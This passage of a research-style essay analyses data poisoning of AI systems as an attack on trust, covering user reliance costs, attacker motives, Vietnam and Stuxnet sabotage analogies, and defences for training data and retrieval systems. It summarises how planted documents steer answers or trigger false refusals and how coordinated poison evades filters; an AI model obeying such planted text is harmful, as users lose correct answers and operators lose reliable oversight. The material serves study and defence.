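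The experiments removed the main attraction of AI tools, saving work. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies had to make their own predictions even if they had chosen to have their bonus based on the model's, so rejecting the model took no extra effort. By contrast, someone who gives up a chatbot has to write the email or search the web themselves.

That experiment also gave participants an all-or-nothing choice. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same three researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can do much more, such as edit a draft, ask again, or keep using the chatbot for recipes but stop asking it about medicine.

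Many real users also never find out about an error. In the betting game, people learned the truth after every answer and met five confident errors in a row, in sessions averaging less than seven minutes. If a chatbot gets 2% of answers wrong and its user recognises one error in five, the user will notice an average of one error every 250 questions, or one every 50 days at five questions a day. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that long gaps between uses might also weaken the feelings that an error causes.

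The experiments mostly measure reliance while the market figures measure use, so the two sets of findings may be compatible. More people could be using chatbots while each checks the answers more carefully. If poisoning made users more careful, the tool would save them less time, and neither Pew's survey nor OpenAI's count would show that loss.

### Errors that people know to be sabotage

None of these experiments tested how people react when they know that an attacker caused the errors. People might be more forgiving, since the robot study on explanations suggests that an outside cause partly excuses a machine. A user who hears that pranksters planted one silly story may see no reason to doubt the system's other answers.

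Counting right and wrong answers is a sensible way to predict a system's accuracy only if errors keep coming at roughly the same rate. An attacker can choose when errors occur and on which subjects, so 500 good answers are weaker evidence that the next one will be good. A regular user whose trust would hardly change after ordinary mistakes might have reason to lose it quickly if the errors could be sabotage.

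Researchers could test this by showing several groups the same errors, telling one group that they were sabotage and another that they were ordinary faults, and comparing how much each group bets afterwards. The result would matter mainly once an attack became public. Until then, most people using a poisoned system would assume its errors were ordinary, so the existing experiments are a reasonable guide to their reactions.

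## Who gains when an AI tool is distrusted

An attacker who wants people to stop relying on an AI tool gains from every user who gives up on it, including users who never saw a false answer. By contrast, a company that plants flattering reviews where chatbots will find them needs people to keep believing chatbots. Its gain is roughly the number of people who ask about its product, times the share who act on the answer, times the profit from each. If clumsy reviews cause half of the people who would have acted on the answer to ignore it, the company loses half its gain.

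### What each attacker wants

Protesters who object to AI in general have the simplest aim, because they don't mind which product people abandon. It also helps them if doubts about one product spread to others.

Data owners only need the developers who collect training data to become distrustful. An artist who uses Nightshade, for example, wants companies to leave the pictures alone or pay for them. Public distrust of image generators could even hurt the artist, because a company without customers can't pay for licences.

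A commercial rival wants customers to leave the poisoned product for its own. Suppose poisoning drives 20,000 customers away from one chatbot, and 12,000 of them join the rival's. If the scandal also makes 15,000 of the rival's existing customers give up AI, the rival ends up with 3,000 fewer customers than before. It gains only if people blame the other company alone. Spreading poison across the open web is a poor way to achieve this, because the poison may end up in the rival's own training data.

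A state may want an adversary's army or industry to do without a useful AI tool, or may want to discredit a tool that contradicts its propaganda. In NPR's test, popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, so those governments might benefit if people trusted chatbots less. Whether they want that is a guess, because spreading the stories is evidence only that they want people to believe them.

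| Attacker | Possible gain from distrust | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Protesters | People use AI less, or companies develop it more slowly | Public statements by campaigners |
| Data owners | Companies stop taking their work, or pay for it | Nightshade's developers state this aim, which concerns developers' trust in data |
| Commercial rivals | Customers change products | Conjecture |
| States | An adversary works more slowly or less well | Accounts of older sabotage, but only proposals and scenarios for AI |

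### What distrust costs a user

How much an attacker achieves depends on what users do once they have doubts. Suppose a correct answer saves a user 10 minutes of work, while an error that the user doesn't notice costs 190 minutes, because colleagues later have to trace a wrong figure and redo everything based on it. If the tool is right with probability $p$ and the user never checks, the average gain per question, in minutes, is

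$$10p-190(1-p)=200p-190$$

Using the tool's answers unchecked saves time only if the tool is right more than 95% of the time. At 98% accuracy, it saves 6.0 minutes a question. If poisoning lowers accuracy to 94%, the user loses 2.0 minutes a question compared with not using the tool.

The user can also check every answer. Assume that a check takes $c$ minutes and catches every error, and that the user then does the rejected work by hand. Checked use is worth

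$$10p-c$$

If checking an answer takes 4 minutes, the poisoned tool still saves the user 5.4 minutes a question, only 0.6 less than before the attack. (If the check misses a tenth of the errors, the saving is about 4.3 minutes.) If checking takes 10 minutes, using the tool and checking its answers loses the user 0.6 minutes a question. The user then abandons the tool and loses the 6.0 minutes it used to save.

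The same fall in accuracy can merely annoy users or make them abandon the product, depending on how much work it takes to check the output. A programmer can often check generated code quickly by running existing tests. Someone who asks for a summary of a long contract can check it properly only by reading the contract, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

Users act on the accuracy they believe the tool has, which may differ from its real accuracy. The table shows the tool's value, in minutes per question, for users who choose the best option given that belief.

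| Real accuracy | Accuracy users believe | Checking takes 4 minutes | Checking takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 6.0, unchecked | 6.0, unchecked |
| 94% | 98% | −2.0, unchecked | −2.0, unchecked |
| 94% | 94% | 5.4, checked | 0, abandoned |
| 98% | 94% | 5.8, checked | 0, abandoned |

In the last row, users have heard that the tool was poisoned, but it wasn't. If checking its answers takes a lot of work, they lose exactly as much as they would from real poisoning that they knew about. Spreading a rumour also takes much less effort than getting 25 million files of faulty code into a training set. Users who check every answer will soon see that the tool is right 98% of the time and relax. A false rumour lasts longest when checking takes a lot of work, because users who have left no longer see the tool's answers.

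The case in the second row is the worst for users, because they keep trusting a tool that now harms them. An attacker who only wants to hurt people would therefore prefer the poisoning to go unnoticed.

The 95% threshold depends on the stakes. If an unnoticed error wasted 9,990 minutes instead of 190, the tool would have to be right 99.9% of the time to be worth using unchecked. Where a mistake can kill, a handful of failures may make people stop trusting their equipment. Armies tried to create this kind of distrust long before AI existed.

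### Doctored ammunition in Vietnam

In August 1967 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a plan to slip exploding cartridges into the supplies of North Vietnamese and Viet Cong troops. The Studies and Observations Group (SOG), a secret American unit, carried it out under the name Project Eldest Son. Plaster (2008), who planted some of the ammunition himself, describes the operation in *Project Eldest Son*.

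The CIA's technicians doctored 11,565 rifle cartridges, as well as some machine-gun and mortar ammunition. SOG teams left them in enemy depots and in the magazines of dead soldiers. They never put more than one in a magazine, belt or can, so if a rifle blew up, anyone who checked the remaining cartridges would find nothing wrong. By July 1969 the teams had planted 3,638 rifle cartridges, a tiny number for an army at war.

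SOG wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that China was sending them bad ammunition. Colonel Steve Cavanaugh, who commanded SOG from 1968, told Plaster that the purpose was not to kill the soldier who fired the weapon. SOG forged Viet Cong documents meant to alarm readers by playing down the problem. One read, "only a few thousand such cases have been found thus far". American military newspapers also warned American troops that captured weapons might explode, and SOG left a technical report with the same warning in a Saigon bar whose owners it suspected of working for the enemy.

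The forgeries had the effect described in the last row of the table. A soldier who believed them had reason to doubt every cartridge, and checking didn't help because only an expert could spot the ones SOG had tampered with.

Plaster reports that radio intercepts showed the enemy's highest commanders worrying about exploding weapons, Chinese quality control and sabotage. He calls the project a total success in this sense, but adds that with covert deception "you can never quite be sure". The intercepts don't show that soldiers fired less or that Hanoi trusted Beijing less.

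After American newspapers and magazines revealed the project in 1969, SOG planted the rest of its stock with less care. Its officers thought the sabotage was useful even when the enemy knew about it, because the enemy would have to keep asking which ammunition was safe. The project also harmed the Americans. A captured rifle exploded and seriously injured one of their soldiers, and SOG, which had been using captured ammunition in its own weapons, had to buy replacement ammunition through a Finnish middleman.

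### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at very high speed. According to *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (The New York Times, 2012), the United States and Israel developed the worm.

Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) reconstructs from the code how Stuxnet worked. An early version closed valves so that pressure built up in the centrifuges, while replaying 21 seconds of earlier sensor readings in a loop so that the operators' screens showed a normal plant. A later version changed the speed of the rotors about once a month. It first raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, then a month later slowed the rotors almost to a stop before speeding them up again.

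The attackers could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once by letting the pressure rise until the gas solidified. Langner concludes that they chose a weak weapon to shorten the machines' lives and make the control systems "appear beyond their understanding" to Iran's engineers. Sudden destruction would have achieved little more, because Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges for the 4,000 it was running in summer 2010, and the cause would have been easy to find.

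Officials gave the journalist David Sanger accounts that fit this reading. One architect of the early attacks said in The New York Times that the Iranians were expected to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. In GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger quotes another official as saying, "It was to make them feel stupid", and reports that Iran fired staff and took centrifuges offline while it looked for the fault.

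This is good evidence of intent, but it comes from unnamed officials speaking to one reporter and from one expert's inferences. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, wrote that Stuxnet's specific goals were not fully understood. Sources also disagree about its effect. GBH gives an internal American estimate that the attacks delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, which some outside experts reject. The Belfer Center's *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes* puts the delay at only about a year. Neither estimate separates the time Iran lost to broken machines from the time it lost to confusion.

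Stuxnet depended on operators trusting their screens, so that they would doubt their machines and themselves. If a poisoned model passed its developer's tests but failed in use, the company's engineers might similarly spend months looking for a fault in their own methods.

Fast16, an older piece of malware, looks more like an attack on AI because it silently altered the results of programs for high-precision calculation and physical simulation. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* dates its use to 2005, and Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, considers it almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, for use against Iran. But it did harm only while engineers believed the results, so it resembles steering more than an attack on trust. Its discovery would give them reason to doubt every earlier calculation, though we can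 only guess whether its makers wanted that.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A North Vietnamese soldier who distrusted Chinese cartridges still had to fire them, because he had almost no other ammunition. Most people who distrust a chatbot can use a different one or do the work themselves. Distrust is therefore more likely to change what AI users do than what those soldiers did, but it does less harm to each user.

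Rifles rarely explode, so one explosion is strong evidence that something is wrong with the ammunition. People already know that chatbots make mistakes, so they learn little from one more wrong answer. Iran's centrifuges are a closer comparison to chatbots because they often broke down even without sabotage. Those breakdowns helped hide the sabotage but also made it harder to tell how much damage the worm had done.

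The saboteurs in both cases knew their targets much better than someone who poisons web pages knows an AI company. Sanger describes how American officials built a replica of the Natanz plant and tested the worm on real centrifuges, but a campaigner can't test poisoned pages on a company's next training run in advance.

Finally, nobody could recall thousands of cartridges scattered through the jungle, but a company can remove a planted document from its search index for every user at once. The effects of poisoned data are harder to remove from a trained model.

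### Trust in military decision aids

Armed forces increasingly want AI to sort intelligence and recommend actions, and their analysts have considered what happens if an enemy corrupts it. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies report for the US Air Force, uses the term "AI corruption" for manipulation that denies or degrades the use of a system, as well as manipulation that produces misleading results. An enemy could sometimes do this without breaking into a network. The report says that camouflage and deception can poison the data that sensors collect, and that retraining a system on battlefield data gives the enemy a chance to influence it.

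The same report is sceptical about much of the research. It finds that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's protected systems. It also finds that the effect of hostile attacks on people and AI working together "has not been well understood", though this is the effect that matters for an attack on trust.

*Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), a MITRE report prompted partly by US intelligence agencies' interest in automation, lists "unreliable execution" among the possible results of poisoning. It also says that being unable to establish justified confidence in machine learning systems hinders their adoption. Together, these points suggest that an enemy could keep a military tool out of use by poisoning it, or by making commanders think it was poisoned. The report does not describe an enemy with that plan.

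The reliance calculation suggests why commanders might easily be put off using an AI tool. A wrong target can cost lives, so they need very high accuracy, and checking a recommendation takes time when speed is the main reason for having the tool. But if they currently trust it too much, an enemy who made them more cautious would help them.

### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) discuss sabotage between states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that a state trying to dominate others with superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. Insiders might tamper with training data, or hackers might quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performed worse than expected, which the paper compares to Stuxnet. If that failed, rivals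 could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

This is a documented proposal to use poisoning to keep a rival from having a powerful model. The leaders of the rival project might lose confidence and decide that a training run wasn't worth the risk, even if the public trusted AI as much as before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which includes "model poisoning" in a similar scenario, suggests that the threat of sabotage alone could make countries hold back.

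Poisoning is a poor threat in one respect, because a threat deters only if the other side knows about it. A government whose model turned out badly because of hidden poison might blame its engineers and try again. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list further differences from nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation, but nobody has agreed how much AI progress would justify an attack. Sabotage may also fail, the victim may not know who did it, and a state that attacks a data centre risks a war.

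In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the danger of sabotage can deter a state even if it doesn't know who would carry it out. They also say that rivals can clarify their limits through talks, and that automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act.

A harder objection, which they quote from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is that a government which stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Let the project be worth $V$, let sabotage succeed with probability $s$, and let $K$ be any further loss that comes with successful sabotage. Compared with stopping, carrying on is worth

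$$(1-s)V-sK$$

If $K$ is zero, a government does better to carry on unless sabotage is certain to work. If $K$ is as large as $V$, it should stop once the chance of sabotage exceeds one half. Hendrycks and Khoja argue, in effect, that $K$ is not zero, because a government that carried on would have to spend heavily on protection and face escalating attacks. But poisoned data by itself adds little to $K$ beyond wasted time and money, so most of the deterrence would have to come from the threat of something worse.

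Other critics worry about that dependence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, in which no side can do better by changing only its own strategy. It also argues that the uncertainty in MAIM makes miscalculation more likely.

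### Why the attack may backfire

When the public notices a failure, the operator can repair it, as DuckDuckGo did with its rabies story. After that, the attack keeps working only if new failures keep appearing or people still distrust the tool after the repair.

Competition also limits the damage. In the reliance calculation, a user whose tool fell from 98% to 94% accuracy lost 6.0 minutes a question if checking took 10 minutes. If a rival tool is right 97% of the time, the user can switch to it and still save 4.0 minutes a question, so the attack loses them only 2.0 minutes. Switching doesn't help if the same poisoned web pages have damaged the rival's model, and the user won't switch if they now believe that all AI tools are poisoned.

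Attackers may depend on the tools they damage. SOG had to replace its own ammunition, and according to Langner, Stuxnet spread to about 100,000 computers around the world. A state that poisons public web pages could corrupt its own companies' training data, and protesters may find faulty AI-written code in their bank's or hospital's software. An attacker with access to one organisation's private documents is less likely to harm itself, but also reaches fewer people.

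Less trust can also leave users better off. If people believe a tool is 98% accurate when it is really 94% accurate, making them more suspicious raises its value from −2.0 to 5.4 minutes a question when checking takes 4 minutes, and to zero when checking takes 10. The same suspicion only harms users of a tool that really is 98% accurate. When checking takes 10 minutes, they lose 6.0 minutes a question, three times what users of the worse tool gain. A general scare about poisoned AI therefore helps on balance only if most of the people who hear it were trusting their tools too much.

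## How well defences detect or contain the poison

Developers usually test a model on ordinary questions before they release it. Indiscriminate poisoning, unlike a backdoor, lowers the score on these questions, so it should be easier to catch. The chance of catching it depends on how far the score falls and how many questions the developer asks.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, and poisoned data brings the next version down to 94%. If the developer tests each version on its own random set of questions, luck alone will make one score a little higher than the other. A common compromise is to accept a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between equally good versions and to catch a real fall 80% of the time. Each version then needs about

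$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

questions, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that go with 5% and 80%. For a fall from 95% to 94%, that is about 6,400 questions per version. A fall to 90% takes only about 340, while a fall of half a point takes nearly 25,000.

The developer needs fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones, because only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong count in the comparison. If 2% of the questions go from right to wrong in the new version and 1% go from wrong to right, about 1,850 questions are enough.

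Narrow poison is much harder to find this way. Suppose it cuts accuracy on one subject from 95% to 45%, and that subject makes up 0.1% of the test. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points, and the developer would need over two million questions per version to detect the drop. Two dozen questions on the subject itself would be plenty. This dilution may be why standard benchmarks missed the false medical claims described earlier. But if the developer tested 100 subjects separately, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a clean update would set off five alarms on average.

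### Telling an attack from an ordinary fault

Developers can't tell from a lower score alone whether poisoning caused it. Users may have started asking about new subjects (called drift), a software update may contain a bug, or the newly collected data may have more accidental mistakes.

The developer can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the old version does just as badly on this month's questions, the questions have changed and the model hasn't. If the old version does better, the developer can train on the old data with the new software. If the resulting model does badly, the problem is probably in the software. If it does well, the problem is probably in the new data. For a retrieval system, the developer can keep the model and restore last month's documents, which takes much less computing than retraining.

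Poison is hard to tell apart from natural mistakes. Careless errors tend to be scattered over many sources and subjects, so a batch of errors that share a claim, a source or a date is suspicious. But honest websites copy each other's mistakes, and an attacker can spread poison over many accounts. The data may never show whether the errors were deliberate. Intent matters mainly because an attacker is likely to try again.

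### Testing each item before training on it

Nelson and colleagues proposed Reject On Negative Impact, a defence against their own SpamBayes attack. It measures how a message would affect the filter before the filter learns from it. The defence draws 20 messages for training and 50 for testing. It trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new message, then compares their mistakes on the 50. It does this five times with fresh samples and rejects the message if the average harm is too large.

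With so few messages to learn from, one more has a visible effect. Learning from an attack message made the filter classify at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages correctly on average, while ordinary spam reduced the number by at most 4.4. The trial used seven variants of the attack, 15 times each, and 120 ordinary spam messages. A threshold between the two figures caught every attack message with no false alarms. With only 120 ordinary spam messages tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 2.5%, but a false alarm here only means that the filter has one fewer example of spam to learn from.

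The defence could not detect the attack that hides a rival's bid. That attack targets a message that hasn't arrived yet, so its effect may not show up in the test messages.

Testing each training example by its effect on the model also takes a lot of computing. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that checking 1,000 examples means training a model 1,000 times. SpamBayes learns by counting words, so it can be retrained quickly, but nobody could retrain a large language model for every web page. Checking pages one at a time would also miss poison that works only in large amounts, because no single page among millions changes the model measurably.

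Nelson and colleagues' second defence leaves the poison in the training data and adjusts the score thresholds for labelling a message "spam" or "unsure". The attack raises the scores of all mail, but spam may still score higher than legitimate mail. With the adjusted thresholds, the filter never sent legitimate mail to the spam folder. However, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training data, it marked almost all the real spam as "unsure", so the user would have to sort that spam by hand.

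### Discarding what looks unusual

An approach that takes less computation is to remove the most unusual examples before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five such filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Two measure how far an example lies from the centre of its class, one overall and the other only along the line between the two class centres. The other three measure the example's distance from its nearest neighbours, how badly a model trained on all the data fits it, and how far it departs from the main patterns in the data. Each filter removed 5% of the examples in each class.

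The filters stopped all the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried, but not new attacks designed to evade them. With 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The attacker had coordinated the poisoned examples so that each looked normal beside the others. Koh and colleagues note that methods for finding anomalies are suited to errors that arise independently.

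These tests favoured the attacker, who knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, and was attacking simple linear classifiers. The attacks were also less effective on some datasets. One raised the error on dogs and fish only from 1% to 8%, and it barely affected handwritten 1s and 7s. A filter that an attacker can get past is still worth having, because it can limit how extreme the poisoned examples are.

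Each filter discards 5% of the data, made up of unusual examples, whether or not there has been an attack. That could hurt a language model in particular, if Halder and colleagues are right that it has to learn some things from rare, extreme examples.

Müller and colleagues' filter trains a model on all the data, then uses it to estimate how likely each example's label is. Clean examples outnumber poisoned ones, so the model should rate most false labels as unlikely. The filter sorts the examples by this likelihood and discards those below the steepest rise, rather than a fixed share. It then trains again on the rest and repeats the process. On seven small datasets with 10% poison, this raised average accuracy from 89% to 94%, compared with 96% for models trained on clean data.

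The paper gives false-positive and false-negative rates of about 2% each. These must be shares of the whole dataset, because otherwise the 9% it lists for both kinds of error when examples are discarded at random would not make sense. Poison made up about 10% of the data, so a false-negative rate of 2.2% means the filter missed roughly a fifth of the poison. On a spam dataset, it missed more than half. When the data contained no poison, the filter threw out 1.9% of it, and accuracy hardly changed. The test attacks all used false labels, which this filter is designed to detect, so it may do much worse against poison with correct labels, such as the SpamBayes messages or Lu and colleagues' altered images.

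When poison is rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can remove far more good documents than poisoned ones. For example, a collection of 155 million documents, about the size of the training set for the largest model in the 250-document experiment, might contain 250 poisoned ones. A filter that catches 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly rejects 1% of good ones would remove about 237 poisoned documents and 1.55 million good ones. If poison made up 1% of the collection, as an attempt at general damage might require, the same filter would remove roughly one good document for each poisoned one.

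### Filters for retrieved documents

A retrieval system can check documents when they enter the collection or when a search fetches them. The simplest check is whether a document reads like normal text. Shafran and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high for gibberish, and got an average of 291 for their blocking documents and 16 for clean ones. When they compared a planted document with a clean one, the planted one scored higher about 95% of the time. But fluent blocking documents pass this check. Li and colleagues planted invented records whose perplexity overlapped with that of clean documents, and Zhang and colleagues report that their soft-failure documents also evade such filters.

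Li and colleagues also tried six other defences against the invented records. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 still refused to answer, as a percentage:

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 69 | 95 |
| Reword the question | 74 | 44 | 95 |
| Look for hidden commands | 77 | 71 | 83 |
| Check that the passage is relevant | 71 | 67 | 79 |
| Check that the document is plausible | 75 | 65 | 92 |
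| Use a fake-news classifier | 54 | 67 | 77 |
| Have a model review each refusal | 76 | 66 | 94 |

None of the defences worked well on all three collections. The review of refusals failed because the planted document supplied a believable reason to refuse. In two cases, the search for hidden commands left slightly more refusals than no defence. Li and colleagues attribute this to such filters, which can remove sound passages while keeping the planted one, so the model has fewer sound passages to work with.

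Rewording questions can also lose answers. Shafran and colleagues found that, depending on the model, this happened in 5% to 14% of cases, while rewording gained an answer in 6% to 10%. In one case, the software mistook a question about why people celebrate Holi "in hindi" for a translation request, and the system explained Passover instead.

A filter can also look good for a trivial reason. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tests a defence with three layers, the first of which scores the text of each document. The planted documents all scored exactly 0.500, and the filter blocked them only because its rule was "0.5 or more" rather than "more than 0.5". When the attacker changed the one feature behind that score, all 500 planted documents passed this layer, leaving only the other two to stop them.

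### Weighting sources

Another option is to judge a document by where it comes from. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) surveys defences for each stage of a retrieval system and describes several of this kind. RAGRank adds a source's authority to its search score, and ReliabilityRAG combines the reliability of sources with how well they agree.

Weighing sites by their authority makes it less useful for an attacker to set up many new websites, since each starts with little authority. It helps less when the attacker can post on a site that already has high authority, such as Reddit, unless the system weighs individual authors too. It also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. If a small local paper is the only source to report that a bridge has closed, a system that trusts only well-known sources will keep directing people to the bridge.

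### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that limits how much any one retrieved passage can affect the answer. The model first answers the question from each passage separately. In one version, the program then counts the keywords in these answers, keeps the ones that occur often enough, and has the model write a final answer from those words alone.

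Suppose someone asks for the highest mountain and the search fetches ten passages, one of them planted. Six answers mention Everest, one mentions Tibet, and the planted passage produces "Fuji". With Xiang and colleagues' standard settings and ten usable answers, the defence keeps only words that occur in at least two answers, so it drops "Fuji". The attacker could instead make the planted passage mention Tibet, which would give that word the second answer it needs to be kept, but can't introduce a new word or remove "Everest".

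The attacker therefore has only a limited number of possible effects, so a program can generate the final answer for each and record the worst. If even the worst answer is right, the question has a certificate, meaning that no single planted passage, whatever its text, can make the system get it wrong. On a set of questions about recent news, one model answered 71% correctly with RobustRAG and 69% without it, and 38% of the questions had a certificate. Against two known attacks, the defended system did better than the certified 38%, answering 72% correctly, while the undefended system answered 5% and 16% correctly.

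The certificate covers blocking as well as steering, because a refusal doesn't contain the right answer and so counts as wrong. But an answer counts as right if the correct phrase appears anywhere in it, even next to something false. Computing a certificate requires the right answer and the clean passages, so it measures how the system did on test questions, and users can't rely on it to check whether a new answer is safe. The figures above assume one planted passage in ten, and with five in ten, no question had a certificate.

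RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long to answer. Short answers lost little quality, but with the same model, scores for short biographies fell from 78 out of 100 to between 63 and 71. Questions that require combining facts from several passages are also a problem, because the model processes each passage separately. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work.

The guarantee doesn't cover how many planted passages the search will fetch. Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, a paper for that year's Web Conference, planted three passages per question that all made the same false claim in different words. At least one reached the top five for 94% of questions. All three did for 53%, so for those questions a tiny share of the collection made up most of what the model read. RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer 23% of the time when one of the five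 passages was planted, 52% when two were, and 59% when three were.

### Looking for passages that agree too well

Li, Guo and Xu use that agreement as a warning sign. Planted passages have to resemble the question, or the search won't fetch them, and they have to resemble each other because they make the same claim. The researchers' detector, CoordGuard, compares the texts' embeddings. For every pair of passages it calculates

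$$W_{ij}=S_{ij}\,\min(s_i,s_j)$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the two passages and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are their similarities to the question. Taking the smaller of the two means that a pair scores high only if both passages are close to the question. CoordGuard links pairs whose scores are unusually high for that question, which gives it groups of passages, and removes the most suspicious group.

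It can do this for every question, or only when the group looks more suspicious than groups in clean results usually do. The table compares both settings with other defences on Natural Questions. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns cover questions where the search fetched at least one planted passage.

| Defence | Right answers without an attack | Right answers under attack | Attacker's answer under attack |
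|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 15.8 | 57.6 |
| RobustRAG | 21.6 | 14.9 | 51.2 |
| TrustRAG, first stage (an earlier filter that groups passages) | 29.9 | 18.7 | 31.3 |
| CoordGuard, every question | 19.2 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| CoordGuard, suspicious groups only | 31.5 | 21.2 | 33.1 |

The stricter setting greatly reduces steering but removes passages from about 90% of clean results, because clean passages about the same fact also resemble each other and the question. If a share $a$ of questions is under attack, the strict setting gains $4.2a$ percentage points of right answers and loses $13.6(1-a)$, compared with no defence. It therefore produces more right answers overall only if attackers target over three quarters of all questions. The milder setting breaks even at about a fifth. An operator might still choose the strict setting where a planted falsehood would do much more harm than an ordinary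 mistake.

Another version of the milder setting stepped in on 51% of attacked questions but also raised false alarms on 10% of clean ones.

Removing the poison often doesn't restore the right answer. Among questions where the attack had worked, the model under the strict setting gave the right answer 21% of the time, the attacker's answer 12% of the time, and some other wrong answer 61% of the time. Those other wrong answers thwart an attacker who wanted one particular lie, but they still help one who only wanted the system to look unreliable.

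CoordGuard also did worst against a single planted passage, which has no partner to form a group with. Blocking attacks usually need only one.

### Watching the system in use

Some poison will get past every filter, so operators also need to watch a system after release. One way is to ask it the same check questions every day and compare the answers. If a planted document affects a random 0.1% of questions, 1,000 check questions have a 63% chance of including at least one that it affects, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. These figures assume that the affected questions are random, but an attacker who finds out which questions the operator uses can avoid them. The operator should therefore keep the questions secret and replace some from time to time. Some answers also change for good reasons, so somebody has to keep the list of expected answers up to date.

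Check questions are nearly useless against a false story that nobody anticipated. For example, no reasonable list of questions would have covered the claim that Donald Trump died of rabies.

Refusal rates are easy to record and can quickly show a broad blocking attack on a busy service. Suppose a system gets 100,000 questions a day and normally refuses 3,000. If an attacker blocks another 1.2% of requests, refusals rise to nearly 4,200, whereas chance usually moves the total by only a hundred or so. On a company's internal tool with 500 questions a day, the same attack would raise refusals from 15 to about 21, and a count that high happens by chance roughly once every two weeks. Blocking a handful of questions wouldn't show in either total, so it helps to count refusals by subject as well.

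Counting refusals misses soft failures. To find those, an operator could have a second model score a sample of answers for vagueness, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiments. The operator has to compare the score with the system's past scores, because some hedging reflects real uncertainty. A change in the kinds of questions people ask will also shift the score. An operator who responds by training the model to sound more certain could end up with more confident falsehoods.

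Users find some errors that test questions miss, and they are most likely to report absurd answers. They rarely report vague answers or errors they didn't recognise. If one user in five recognises a false answer and one in 100 of those complains, the operator will receive one complaint for every 500 false answers. People who want to discredit a system can also report errors that never happened. The operator can check complaints by storing each question, the answer and the documents it drew on, but this gives users less privacy.

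Complaints may come too late to contain poisoning aimed at trust, because the person who reports a ridiculous answer may already have posted a screenshot of it.

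## How a poisoned system is repaired

An operator who discovers poisoned answers has to limit the harm, find the cause, remove it, and show that it is gone. The difficulty depends mainly on where the poison is. The operator of a retrieval system can delete a planted document, as DuckDuckGo probably did to correct its rabies answer. If the poison was in the training data, its effect is spread over the model's parameters, so the operator may have to go back to an earlier version or train a new model.

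The operator can limit the harm before anyone knows the cause by switching off the affected feature, restoring last month's model, or excluding recently added documents from search. Each of these also takes something useful away from users, so the operator still needs to find the poison.

### Tracing a planted document

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe RAGForensics, a tool that starts from a question and a wrong answer reported by a user. It repeats the search and has a language model judge whether each of the five fetched passages would lead to the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true. It sets the suspicious passages aside and searches again, because more planted documents may have ranked just below the first five. It stops once it has five passages that look innocent.

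The researchers tested the method on three steering attacks and three document collections, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of passages correctly and missed at most 3.2% of planted passages.

RAGForensics does much worse with blocking documents, as several of the same researchers found in a later paper, *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). It missed 61% of the documents made with Shafran and colleagues' trial-and-error attack on Natural Questions and 84% on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, deleting the documents it flagged didn't weaken the attack at all. According to the researchers, instructions inside the planted documents mislead the language model that does the judging.

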